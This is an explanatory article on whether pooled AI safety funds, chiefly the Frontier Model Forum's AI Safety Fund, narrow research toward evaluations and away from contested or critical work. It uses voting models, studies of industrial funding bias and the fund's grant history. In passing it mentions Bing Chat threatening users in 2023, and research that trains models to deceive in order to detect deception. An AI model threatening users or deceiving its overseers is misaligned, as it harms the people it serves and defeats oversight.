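# Whether pooled AI safety funds drift toward lowest-common-denominator research

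## What pooled AI safety funds are and what the drift claim says

A pooled AI safety fund takes contributions from several organisations and awards research grants under a shared name and process. Its members may be companies that build AI models, governments or charitable foundations, and they may give money, computing power or data. Critics say that such a fund tends to support work no member objects to, chiefly tests of AI models, and to leave aside research that is disputed or might embarrass a member. Drift here means that pooling itself narrows what a fund supports. Defenders answer that a coalition brings more money, more authority and better access to AI systems than a single funder can.

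### Safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. Some of it measures what models can do, and some builds safeguards around them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines alignment research, the part most at issue here, as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight.

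Much of this work happens inside developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest happens in universities, nonprofit institutes and small firms, which need outside money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest outside funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose only donor at the time was the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million.

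Governments provide a growing share of AI safety funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is doubtful for total funding, because the dataset lists about $335 million in grants from 2024 to mid-2026, less than Manifund records for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone.

Pooled funds are small beside these sums. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists its backers as four philanthropic partners and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that founded the Forum as an industry body. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and UK AISI says its backers include governments, developers, investors and foundations. Some pools exclude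 developers as donors. The Astralis Foundation combines gifts from more than a dozen donors and, according to Manifund, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

In a pooled fund, the members must combine their judgements into one decision, and the decision rule (how the fund combines them) determines how much one reluctant member can block. Several donors can support the same institute without forming a pool. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research institute with many backers, each of which decided separately to give.

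### Evaluations, red-teaming and contested agendas

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on the subject used the word for the whole measurement process, including the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how researchers report results. A benchmark is a standard set of such tests that lets researchers compare many models' scores on the same tasks. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A red team can change its approach as it learns where the system is weak, which makes its findings harder to compare across models.

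A contested agenda is an alignment research programme whose premises or promise informed researchers dispute. The oldest example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent with goals would reason and make decisions, whatever it is made of. Researchers disagree about whether theory that ignores how neural networks work can help explain the systems that companies build. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that such theory stopped convincing donors once experiments on large language models took over the field. Readers still disagreed about its value in the comments on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). One blamed the habits of the agent foundations era for holding back practical ideas, while another thought the study of agents more important than ever because a language model can now produce so many different ones.

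A second example is AI designed to be safe by construction. Researchers want the system's design, or a mathematical proof about the system, to rule out certain harms before anyone switches it on. Britain's research agency ARIA runs a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. But a proof holds only for the formal description of the world it starts from, and sceptics doubt that anyone can write a description of a hospital or a power grid accurate enough to rely on.

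Companies may still welcome contested research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has critics who think it hides deeper problems or makes them worse. Developers adopted it anyway, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. If pools avoid contested agendas, the ones at risk are those with no near-term use in a product.

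### The claim in three parts

The plainest statement of the critics' case comes from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, a charitable fund that launched in December 2023 and had its own reasons to tell donors that industry money was not enough. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* contains all three parts of the claim. Developers favour research that suits their strengths, and the AI Safety Fund accordingly concentrates on red-teaming and on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They neglect other areas, among them alignment theory. And researchers outside the companies may feel freer to dissent or to point out irresponsible conduct. As a claim about pools, this becomes:

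1. Pools favour evaluations and red-teaming.
2. Pools avoid contested agendas.
3. Pools avoid critical research, meaning research whose findings could damage a member's product, conduct or policy position.

One of these can happen without the other. A fund might spend nearly everything on evaluations and still pay for one that embarrasses a member. ARM Fund's argument is about developers' incentives, which would apply equally if a single company funded the research. The drift claim also requires that pooling makes the choice of research narrower than the members' separate choices would have been.

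A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (2026), an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, suggested that evaluations are the common ground because people see them as cooperative, whereas regulation and advocacy cause conflict. The essay itself strongly criticizes evaluations, arguing that evaluators depend on developers for access to models and that their work draws effort away from binding rules. Other commenters replied that several jurisdictions have already passed AI laws and that evaluators helped bring them about. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* makes a more modest defense, that even a bad evaluation gives some information to people who understand what it measures.

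Concentrating on evaluations would do less harm if the evaluations worked well. Critics in this debate use the word "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for misleadingly presenting oneself or one's project as friendlier to alignment than it is, although a commenter recalled hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed a focus on specific, convenient approaches to safety as a safetywashing tactic, which is close to what critics suspect pools of doing.

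Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of a few dozen language models a capabilities score based on the first principal component of the models' results on twelve benchmarks of general ability, which is the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on various safety benchmarks. The correlations were 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences. The team considered anything under 40% low. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. The models date from 2024, but concerns about benchmarks persist. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical,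 epistemic and social shortcomings.

This evidence is less relevant to the AI Safety Fund than it may seem. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is meant to measure capability, so its results should track capability.

Legibility is the most useful idea for the second part of the claim. Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving it mainly brings the release forward. They are more likely to release a system with unsolved illegible problems. Wei Dai adds that these problems are probably illegible to funders too, and therefore neglected. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a companion list, includes the concentration of power in an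 economy run by advanced AI and whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

Wei Dai's argument also applies to pools, though it was not written about them. If a proposal has to make sense to five members instead of one, more people may fail to see its point. The objections to the argument apply to pools too. One commenter doubted that leaders would hold back a system over problems they could plainly see, and suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. If that is right, a pool that passes over illegible work may be choosing well.

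The third part rests on a longer record of companies shaping research about themselves. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. They also cite earlier work finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money or a job from big technology companies. This evidence concerns individual companies, and the paper doesn't establish whether a pool dilutes each member's influence or gives every member a veto.

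### The case for pooling

The counter-view also has three parts: scale, legitimacy and access. On scale, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe and beneficial. This announcement is the company's own account of its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project. It also asks for conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies, roughly the opposite of what critics would expect a member to want.

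Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a news report from July 2025, says that the Alignment Project's opening sum, about $20 million, exceeded the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Pooling is one way to reach this scale, but a government agency or a rich donor can also do it alone. ARIA, for example, had put £59 million into Safeguarded AI on its own.

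A coalition of governments and companies can give a young field legitimacy that one philanthropist cannot, though this is harder to measure. Transformer described the launch as an endorsement of the "legitimacy — and urgency" of the alignment problem, and ministers spoke of a growing global consensus.

Access means computing power, models and expertise that outsiders lack. The UK government offered grant holders up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Membership does not guarantee every kind of access. In its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund funded only research on model versions that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

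None of this contradicts the drift claim directly. A pool could be large, respected and well equipped, and narrow as well.

### Why a list of grants cannot prove drift

Suppose that nearly every grant from a pooled fund goes to evaluations. There are at least three explanations in which pooling did nothing.

A fund's scope, meaning the topics it declares eligible before it sees any proposal, may be narrow from the start, and this may be true of the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named evaluations and red-teaming as the primary focus in October 2023, before the first call for proposals, and tied the fund to a pledge the Forum's members had made at the White House to help outsiders find flaws in their systems. Grants for evaluations therefore fit the fund's original purpose. But the members could have settled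 on that scope because it was the only one they all liked, which would be drift at the founding stage, and we couldn't tell the difference from the grant list.

Applicants may not have proposed other kinds of work, and a list of funded projects omits the rejected proposals that would show whether they did. The pool of possible applicants has also changed. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The figures cover only the events the compiler collected, and just nine of those are from the first period. The direction of change is still believable, partly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where agent foundations began, shifted from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

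Single funders may make the same choices as pooled funds. Thomas Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had given for technical safety that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from one request for proposals on benchmarks, so 2024 may have been an unusual year, but the finding shows that funding can tilt heavily toward evaluations without a committee of developers. Funders can also be cautious about disputed grants without such a committee. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors are private individuals, reserves the right to decline grants it thinks too risky. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals.

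A test of drift therefore needs a baseline: what comparable funders support when they act alone.

### Sorting the grants

To compare one fund with another, it helps to sort grants under four headings:

1. **Evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarks:** work that measures a model or looks for its weaknesses.
2. **Widely accepted protective methods:** techniques that most researchers agree reduce some risk, such as filters that block harmful answers.
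3. **Contested agendas:** programmes such as agent foundations and safety by construction.
4. **Critical research:** work whose findings could damage a member's product, conduct or policy position.

Sorting grants by title is imprecise, and Barnes, who worked mostly from titles, admitted to errors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* of December 2025 lists a "Human Uplift Study" paired with a benchmark, which fits easily under the first heading. It also lists a University of Toronto project on how sanctions work among groups of AI agents, which could be a study of behaviour or a step toward a protective method. The line between the second and third headings also shifts over time, as the history of training on human feedback shows.

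One project can also belong under two headings. An evaluation of a member's released model is a test, but it is also critical research if it shows that the model gives real help to an attacker, and nobody knows the result when the fund awards the grant.

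## How joint decisions could narrow or widen what gets funded

A grant list alone cannot prove drift, so it helps to work out in advance how pooling could cause it. Even if the members' opinions and the budget stay the same, changing the decision rule can produce a very different portfolio.

### Three members and five proposals

Suppose a developer, a government and a foundation set up a pool that can afford three projects. Every member gives each of five proposals a score out of 10. One proposal is an interpretability project, which would try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Another is an incident study, which counts as critical research because it would look at how a developer reports failures of its own systems.

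| Proposal | Developer | Government | Foundation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Red-teaming | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Speculative theory | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Study of a developer's incident reporting | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 |

If any member can veto a proposal it scores below 5, the developer vetoes the incident study, and both the developer and the government veto the theory. The pool then funds the benchmark, the red-teaming and the interpretability project. If the members drop the veto and rank the proposals by average score, the pool funds the same three. But if each member picks its favourite, the pool funds interpretability, the incident study and the theory.

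Three funders acting alone, each with money for one project, would have made those same three picks. In this example, therefore, pooling causes drift under either a veto or an average, even though averaging gives no one the power to block a project. However, the broader portfolio leaves out the benchmark, which every member ranks second or joint second, and its three projects average 5.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the portfolio the members reach by consensus.

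The veto and the average give different results when supporters feel strongly enough. If the government and the foundation both gave the incident study a 9, its average would rise to 6.3 and it would replace interpretability, but under a veto the developer could still block it. Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. With the original scores, the government could get the incident study funded by lowering its score for interpretability to 2 and its score for the theory to 1.

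### What happens as a pool grows

If each member independently blocks a given proposal with probability p, all n members let it through with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.2, that probability is 41% with 4 members and 3% with 16.

Now suppose that any member can fund a proposal alone, and that each wants to with probability q. The proposal fails only if every member declines it, so its chance of a grant is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1, that is 34% with 4 members and 81% with 16. Adding members therefore raises the chance that unusual work is funded, whereas under the first rule it lowers that chance.

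The second formula also describes n separate funders, as long as the applicant can approach all of them and each has money to spare. A pool of this kind funds the same variety of work as its members would separately. *How Philanthropic Collaborations Succeed, and Why They Fail* (Powell, Ditkoff and Twersky, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2019) describes one such pool, Big Bang Philanthropy, a group of 17 funders concerned with global poverty. Its members make their own funding decisions, but each agrees to support at least five of the group's grantees a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund works somewhat like this too, favouring proposals that at least one assessor strongly backs.

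Many rules lie between these extremes. If a pool rejects a proposal only when two or more members object, the proposal's chance of survival becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). For p = 0.2, this doubles the chance with 4 members, from 41% to 82%. With 16 members, it rises only from 3% to 14%. For a coalition with as many kinds of backer as the Alignment Project, the details of the rule could matter more than who the backers are.

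Independence between members' judgements is a strong assumption. If members always agree, a proposal that passes one member passes them all, so its chance of survival stays at 80% however many join. Its chance of finding at least one backer likewise stays at 10%. For an intermediate case, suppose that all members share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| Rule | Members' views | 4 members | 16 members |
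|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can block (p = 0.2) | Independent | 41% | 3% |
| Any member can block (p = 0.2) | Shared half the time | 60% | 41% |
| Any member can fund alone (q = 0.1) | Independent | 34% | 81% |
| Any member can fund alone (q = 0.1) | Shared half the time | 22% | 46% |

Agreement among members thus weakens both effects, while opposed interests make blocking more likely. If no two members object to the same proposal, a proposal's chance of survival falls to 1 − np, which is 20% for 4 members.

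Members' agreement probably varies with the proposal. Four developers are likely to share a dislike of research that supports stricter regulation of them all, so expanding a pool from one developer to four would do little to change whether such research gets funded. A study of one company's product might bother only that company, and its rivals might even welcome it. Members of a pool that combines developers, governments and foundations have different kinds of objections, so a veto does the most damage there.

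### Narrowing without a veto

Members can also narrow a portfolio before anyone scores a proposal. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop, describes a "cycle of bias" with four points at which a sponsor's interests can enter research: the choice of agenda and framing of the question, the method, the conduct of the study, and whether the results appear in full. A fund's scope falls under the first. If the three members in the example had limited their call to tests of AI models, the theory and the incident study would never have reached them. The drift would then have happened when the members founded the fund, even if every later decision was fair.

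Applicants may do some of the narrowing themselves. An application takes weeks to write, so a researcher who believes, rightly or wrongly, that a proposal has a 3% chance will probably write a different one. One grantee told the Stanford Social Innovation Review team that it used to be possible to turn to two or three other funders if one walked away, but with all the big funders around one table, "it's more than a little scary for me and my board". This fear, which comes from pooling itself, gives grantees a reason to stay close to the members' known tastes.

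Researchers who depend on a company for data rather than money have a similar reason for caution. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that fear of losing official access to a platform's data may make researchers less willing to publish work that uses data they collected by other means. They do not measure this effect. Access can also come with formal control. Meta, for example, reserved the right to approve every experimental design in the studies of the 2020 US election it conducted with academics.

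A fund's staff have to worry about members leaving. If a member contributes $3 million a year, and a $300,000 grant raises the chance of that member leaving by ten percentage points, the grant costs the fund another $300,000 in expected income for the next year alone. Staff who reason this way will require a proposal that might drive the member away to be about twice as good as a safe one of the same price, even if the member never complains. Donors do care about control. A fund leader quoted by Bridgespan (2023), a consultancy for nonprofits and donors, said that funders hesitate to give through an intermediary because "they want to retain control over where money goes". The pressure to avoid risky proposals is greatest where one or two members supply most of the budget.

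### Industrial selection

A company can shift a field's conclusions without blocking anyone's proposal or influencing anyone's judgement. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) start from a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

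Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. One of them, Morganroth, published many papers and became influential in the field, and the quicker measure gradually became the default, even among researchers without company money. When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with industry, so the money had not changed his mind.

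Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's honesty. It works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists choose between withholding treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time.
2. In each round, every scientist repeatedly tries the option that seems better so far. Each then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Unfunded scientists run between 50 and 100 trials a round.
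3. Methods differ. Each scientist has a personal success rate for each option, which the model draws at random from a bell curve around the true rate. A scientist whose method flatters the drug will honestly see it do well.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of a scientist already in the field, and the chance of copying any one of them is proportional to how many trials that scientist runs.
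5. The company funds every scientist whose method puts the drug's success rate above a threshold, for example 48%. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.

With this funding, more of the field's evidence comes from methods that favour the drug, and more newcomers learn those methods. Holman and Bruner found that even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made this even less likely. The effect disappeared when all the scientists used the same method, because the company could then no longer select scientists by their methods.

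In the result most relevant to pools, Holman and Bruner added an independent public funder that supported the most productive scientists. This made the bias worse, because company money had already raised the productivity of the scientists it favoured. The independent funder reduced the bias only when it ignored company-funded work in judging a scientist's record.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance how favourable each scientist's method is, which no real company could. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of those it funds. To their surprise, the company still disrupted the scientific consensus. They also added a funder that chose scientists at random. This partly counteracted the bias,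 since the company then needed a more varied community to pull the consensus the wrong way. They did not compare random funding with funding by merit in the same model, and they consider lotteries worth exploring but not proven. Most real proposals for research lotteries screen applications for quality before the draw.

Neither team modelled a pooled fund. Pooling could dilute industrial selection, because a developer with one vote in three has less power to select researchers than a developer spending the same money alone. It could also spread that selection if the government and the foundation judge applicants by publications that earlier company grants paid for. They would then tend to choose the developer's favourites on merit, and the grants would carry the authority of all three funders. Both teams also modelled research on a question with a right answer, whereas choosing between evaluations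 and agent foundations is partly a bet on which questions matter.

### Funding research on other causes

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes a related technique, in which companies pay for accurate and often excellent research on other causes of a harm to which their own products contribute. Coca-Cola funded work on exercise and obesity. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and coal smoke as causes of lung disease. Later, as scientists came to agree on the dangers of second-hand smoke, the tobacco companies publicised other hazards that might explain disease in smokers' spouses, such as household chemicals and radon.

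O'Connor and Freeborn use a simple probability model to show how a company can mislead even a perfectly rational person through its choice of research to fund and publicise. Suppose that pollen and colds are independent causes of sneezing, and that someone is initially 50% confident of having a cold. A bout of sneezing raises this to about 65%. News that the pollen count is high then lowers it again, because pollen can account for the sneezing. Similarly, people who know how common obesity is and learn that inactivity causes much of it should conclude that sugary drinks cause less of it than they had thought. Every study they read may be sound, but the company's choices draw attention away from the strong existing evidence against sugary drinks.

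Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in research on social media, where platforms have supported many studies of how users spread misinformation but fewer of how their own design contributes. The equivalent in AI safety would be a lot of research on malicious users and very little on how developers test and release their models. Red-teaming that looks for ways to misuse a model could add to this imbalance, though it is also useful in its own right. A pool can correct the imbalance if some members pay for research on developers' conduct, but would make it worse if members could veto that research.

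### The joint-decision trap

Governments have a longer record of joint decisions than research funders do. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf compared the European Community with programmes that West Germany's federal and state governments ran jointly after a constitutional reform in 1969. He traced the poor results in both to two conditions. Member governments took part directly in central decisions, and those decisions needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement.

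His clearest case of a lowest common denominator is a national education plan. The first drafts were remarkably progressive, but nine of the eleven state premiers had to agree to the plan, and too few did. Negotiators kept weakening it while public enthusiasm and money ran out, and the governments gave up in 1982.

Officials in other fields learned from this to avoid open conflict. They came to require near-unanimity even where the law allowed majority decisions, and states that would have gained from siding with the federal government did not do so until almost all the others agreed. Scharpf reports similar behavior in research policy, where the federal government and individual states could have acted independently. He thinks the habit is rational for cautious members of a small group, who give up some wins to avoid losing a vote later. A pool with a formal majority rule might therefore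 behave as if every member had a veto, and outsiders could not tell this from its published rules.

What a pool funds also depends on what happens when its members disagree. Before a joint programme exists, members who disagree can still act alone, but once it is running, disagreement usually leaves the existing policy in place. After the 1974 recession, West Germany's regional aid still went mainly to rural areas, although unemployment had become worse in some old industrial regions. The governments could not agree to move the money, so they added special programmes for the industrial regions. A research pool could likewise keep a scope that made sense at launch because one member still prefers it. If the fund instead returned the money to its members when they disagreed, they could spend it separately.

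These jointly decided programmes rose from 6.8% of federal spending in 1970 to 11.2% in 1977, before disappointment set in and their share fell to 7.4% in 1983. Scharpf argues that they grew because each level of government could take full political credit for a project while paying only part of the cost. This supports the defenders' point about scale. It also shows that a pool can raise more money than its members would spend separately and still be slow to change what it supports.

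The evidence for the joint-decision trap comes from case studies, with no control group, of governments that could not easily leave. A company can quit a research fund, which protects it from the trap but also makes its threat to leave more credible. *Fritz W. Scharpf, "The Joint-Decision Trap"*, a later handbook chapter on Scharpf's article, says the theory offers important insights into European decision-making but does not explain all of it.

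### How reviewers score novel proposals

Members may already be somewhat conservative before they combine their views. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores on a 10-point scale. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's identities, and reviewers did not know who else was reviewing.

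The team measured novelty by whether a proposal combined subject keywords that no earlier publication had combined. Slightly novel proposals scored better than those with no novelty, but the most novel fifth scored worse. The penalty was about as large as the gap in scores between the reviewers closest to the topic and those furthest from it, which was roughly one point.

The evidence for this novelty penalty is weaker than the experiment's size suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who reviewed a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust statistically for other differences between proposals. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also could not rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on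 average.

The reviewers scored separately, with no discussion and no veto, so the experiment does not test joint decisions. A single foundation that relied on expert reviewers would face the same penalty on novelty, so the penalty belongs in the baseline against which pooled funds are compared. If reviewers share a distaste for novelty, adding more of them to a pool and averaging their scores will not cancel it out, because their errors are correlated, just as members' objections can be.

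The result about distance is more reliable, because it rests on the random assignment, and it slightly favours pools. Reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own expertise, and those from outside the disease area scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. A pool with a mixed membership brings in more outsiders, who may score a speculative theory higher than specialists would, though their scores may not be better judgements.

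### Funds that take more risk

The most direct evidence against drift comes from studies of philanthropic funds. For a Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Powell, Ditkoff and Twersky surveyed 95 funders and 330 grantees of ten successful collaborative funds, conducted more than 65 interviews, and looked at 15 other collaboratives that had faltered or failed. The funders said that taking more funding risks was a significant benefit of working together. Cost-sharing is a plausible reason. A member that pays a quarter of a project's cost loses a quarter as much if it fails, so a pool can support work that no member would back alone. That would widen the portfolio beyond what the funders would choose separately, which letting members pick favourites cannot do.

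The article gives no percentage for the claim about risk and doesn't compare actual grants. The funders were judging funds they had chosen to join, and the team had picked the ten for their strength. Among the collaboratives that struggled, the most common complaint was a lack of strategic clarity, including mismatched goals. Some of those members may have settled for vague common ground, but ordinary bad planning would explain the complaint equally well.

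*Releasing the Potential of Philanthropic Collaborations* (Powell, Morfit and John, 2021) examined what collaborative funds support, using survey responses from 97 of the nearly 200 funds contacted. Fifteen funds chose racial justice as their main priority from a list of 22, more than chose any other. None of the 25 largest institutional funders explicitly mentioned racial equity or racial justice in its mission statement. About a third of the collaboratives sought change by building fields and movements, and grants for this work made up roughly a quarter of the group's giving in 2020, compared with only 7% among very large philanthropic gifts over a 14-year period. At least ten funds had let nonprofit leaders and community groups make grant decisions.

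These comparisons are loose because they match funds' main priorities against foundations' mission statements, and not all the collaboratives pooled their money. Some were also clients of Bridgespan, which ran the survey. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that joint funding drifts toward work that no funder objects to.

One reason may be that donors often do not vote on grants. Bridgespan compares collaborative funds to mutual funds, whose investors let specialists choose the companies. The blocking formula would not apply to a research pool that let an independent panel decide, although the pool's members could still set its scope and threaten to leave. Shared purpose probably matters too. Donors who joined a racial justice fund presumably supported racial justice already, so they had little reason to block one another's choices. A developer and a foundation that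 wants to scrutinise developers have much less in common, so the success of like-minded donors is weak evidence about how those two would decide together.

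## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pools money from the four developers that founded the Frontier Model Forum and from four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn, and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. The list of backers now includes Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences. The fund has made 23 grants in two rounds.

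### Who has run the fund

The companies announced the fund in October 2023 and chose the Meridian Institute to run it. Meridian is an American nonprofit that brought opposing parties together on subjects such as climate and public health. The Frontier Model Forum said that an advisory committee would support Meridian and would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grant-making experience. Developers therefore had a formal advisory role from the start, though the Forum did not say whether the committee could block a grant.

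This arrangement ended in 2025. On 12 May the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would lay off most of its staff and close within about four months. It cited less upcoming work and a bad funding climate for American nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, has managed the fund directly since then.

Nothing suggests that the developers pushed Meridian out. Meridian was running out of money across all its work, and the AI Safety Fund was one of its many projects. The change of manager also cannot have affected what the fund asked researchers to propose, because the deadlines for both rounds had already passed.

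But the change did remove the one organisation that separated the developers from decisions about grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work on policy or public affairs. None of the fund's philanthropic partners has a seat, but Amazon and Meta do, although neither is listed as a backer of the fund. A board can leave the choice of grants to staff or outside reviewers. The Forum describes the selection for the second round only as a "rigorous review process", so it is unclear whether Meridian's reviewers had already ranked the proposals when the Forum took over.

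According to an unofficial copy of its website, the AI Safety Fund presented its new manager's closeness to industry as an advantage, saying that the Forum had a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to emerging safety priorities. This connection probably helps researchers who want to build tests that companies will use, but it is less reassuring for those who want to study the companies themselves.

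### A scope limited to released models

In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a notice from Meridian announcing that the fund's first grants would go to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers whom the fund had approached, rather than to winners of an open competition. The grantees would develop new methods for evaluating frontier models, including red-teaming and benchmarking. Evaluation had also been the subject of the launch announcement.

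The same notice contained the limit to deployed versions of state-of-the-art models. Taken literally, this excludes a large part of alignment research:

- Agent foundations and most other mathematical theory are not about any particular model, deployed or otherwise.
- Safety by construction concerns systems that nobody has built yet.
- Researchers who study deception sometimes train a model to deceive, to see whether they can detect the habit or remove it. Nobody deploys the result.
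- A new training method has to be tried on a model in training, and outsiders cannot retrain a company's product from the beginning.
- Models that a company is still developing, or uses only internally, are out of bounds until release, although they may be the first to show a new kind of failure.

Interpretability research suffers as well, because it requires access to a model's internal workings, which developers usually keep to themselves for their best systems. Small models are easier to study, but they are not state of the art. The fund's later calls link to the Forum's definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

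The rule is reasonable because deployed models are the ones that can already harm people, and outsiders can test them without asking permission. A fund of about $10 million has to leave out most research anyway. But the rule also suits developers, because it spares them from having to show grantees unreleased systems.

The fund had loosened its scope a little by November 2024, when it opened its first public competitions. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, kept the rule about deployed models and suggested four topics. Three were kinds of test, including tests of whether models can find and exploit new security flaws, and the fourth was forecasting how AI will affect cybersecurity.

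The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity dropped the word "deployed" from its eligibility rules and also accepted research on specialised biological design software. Four of its six topics were evaluations, and the other two were protective methods, unlearning and tamper resistance. Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Tamper resistance aims to stop people who download a model from removing its safeguards. Both methods need access to the weights, so they would have been a poor fit for the original rule.

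A third call covered AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content (material that AI produces). According to a summary on fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the call was for safety evaluations of agents and for systems that verify an agent's identity. Several governments have also pooled money for research on synthetic content.

All three calls limited projects to a year. The two on security capped budgets at $600,000 and listed the same eight criteria, which included practical applicability, clear milestones and direct relevance to frontier models, but not novelty. A proposal for several years of speculative theory would have been too long to be eligible, and a one-year version would have had difficulty meeting at least three of the criteria.

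Both security calls also stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of the funders would not rule out a grant. This offered some protection to a researcher who had publicly criticised OpenAI and wanted to test its models. But the fund accepted only technical research, so a study of how OpenAI reports its own failures would not have qualified.

### The first twelve grants

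The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum sorts their work into three themes: biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and ways of identifying deceptive behaviour in AI. The first theme is evaluation, and the third probably is too. The second could include protective methods, though Meridian had announced the whole round as evaluation research.

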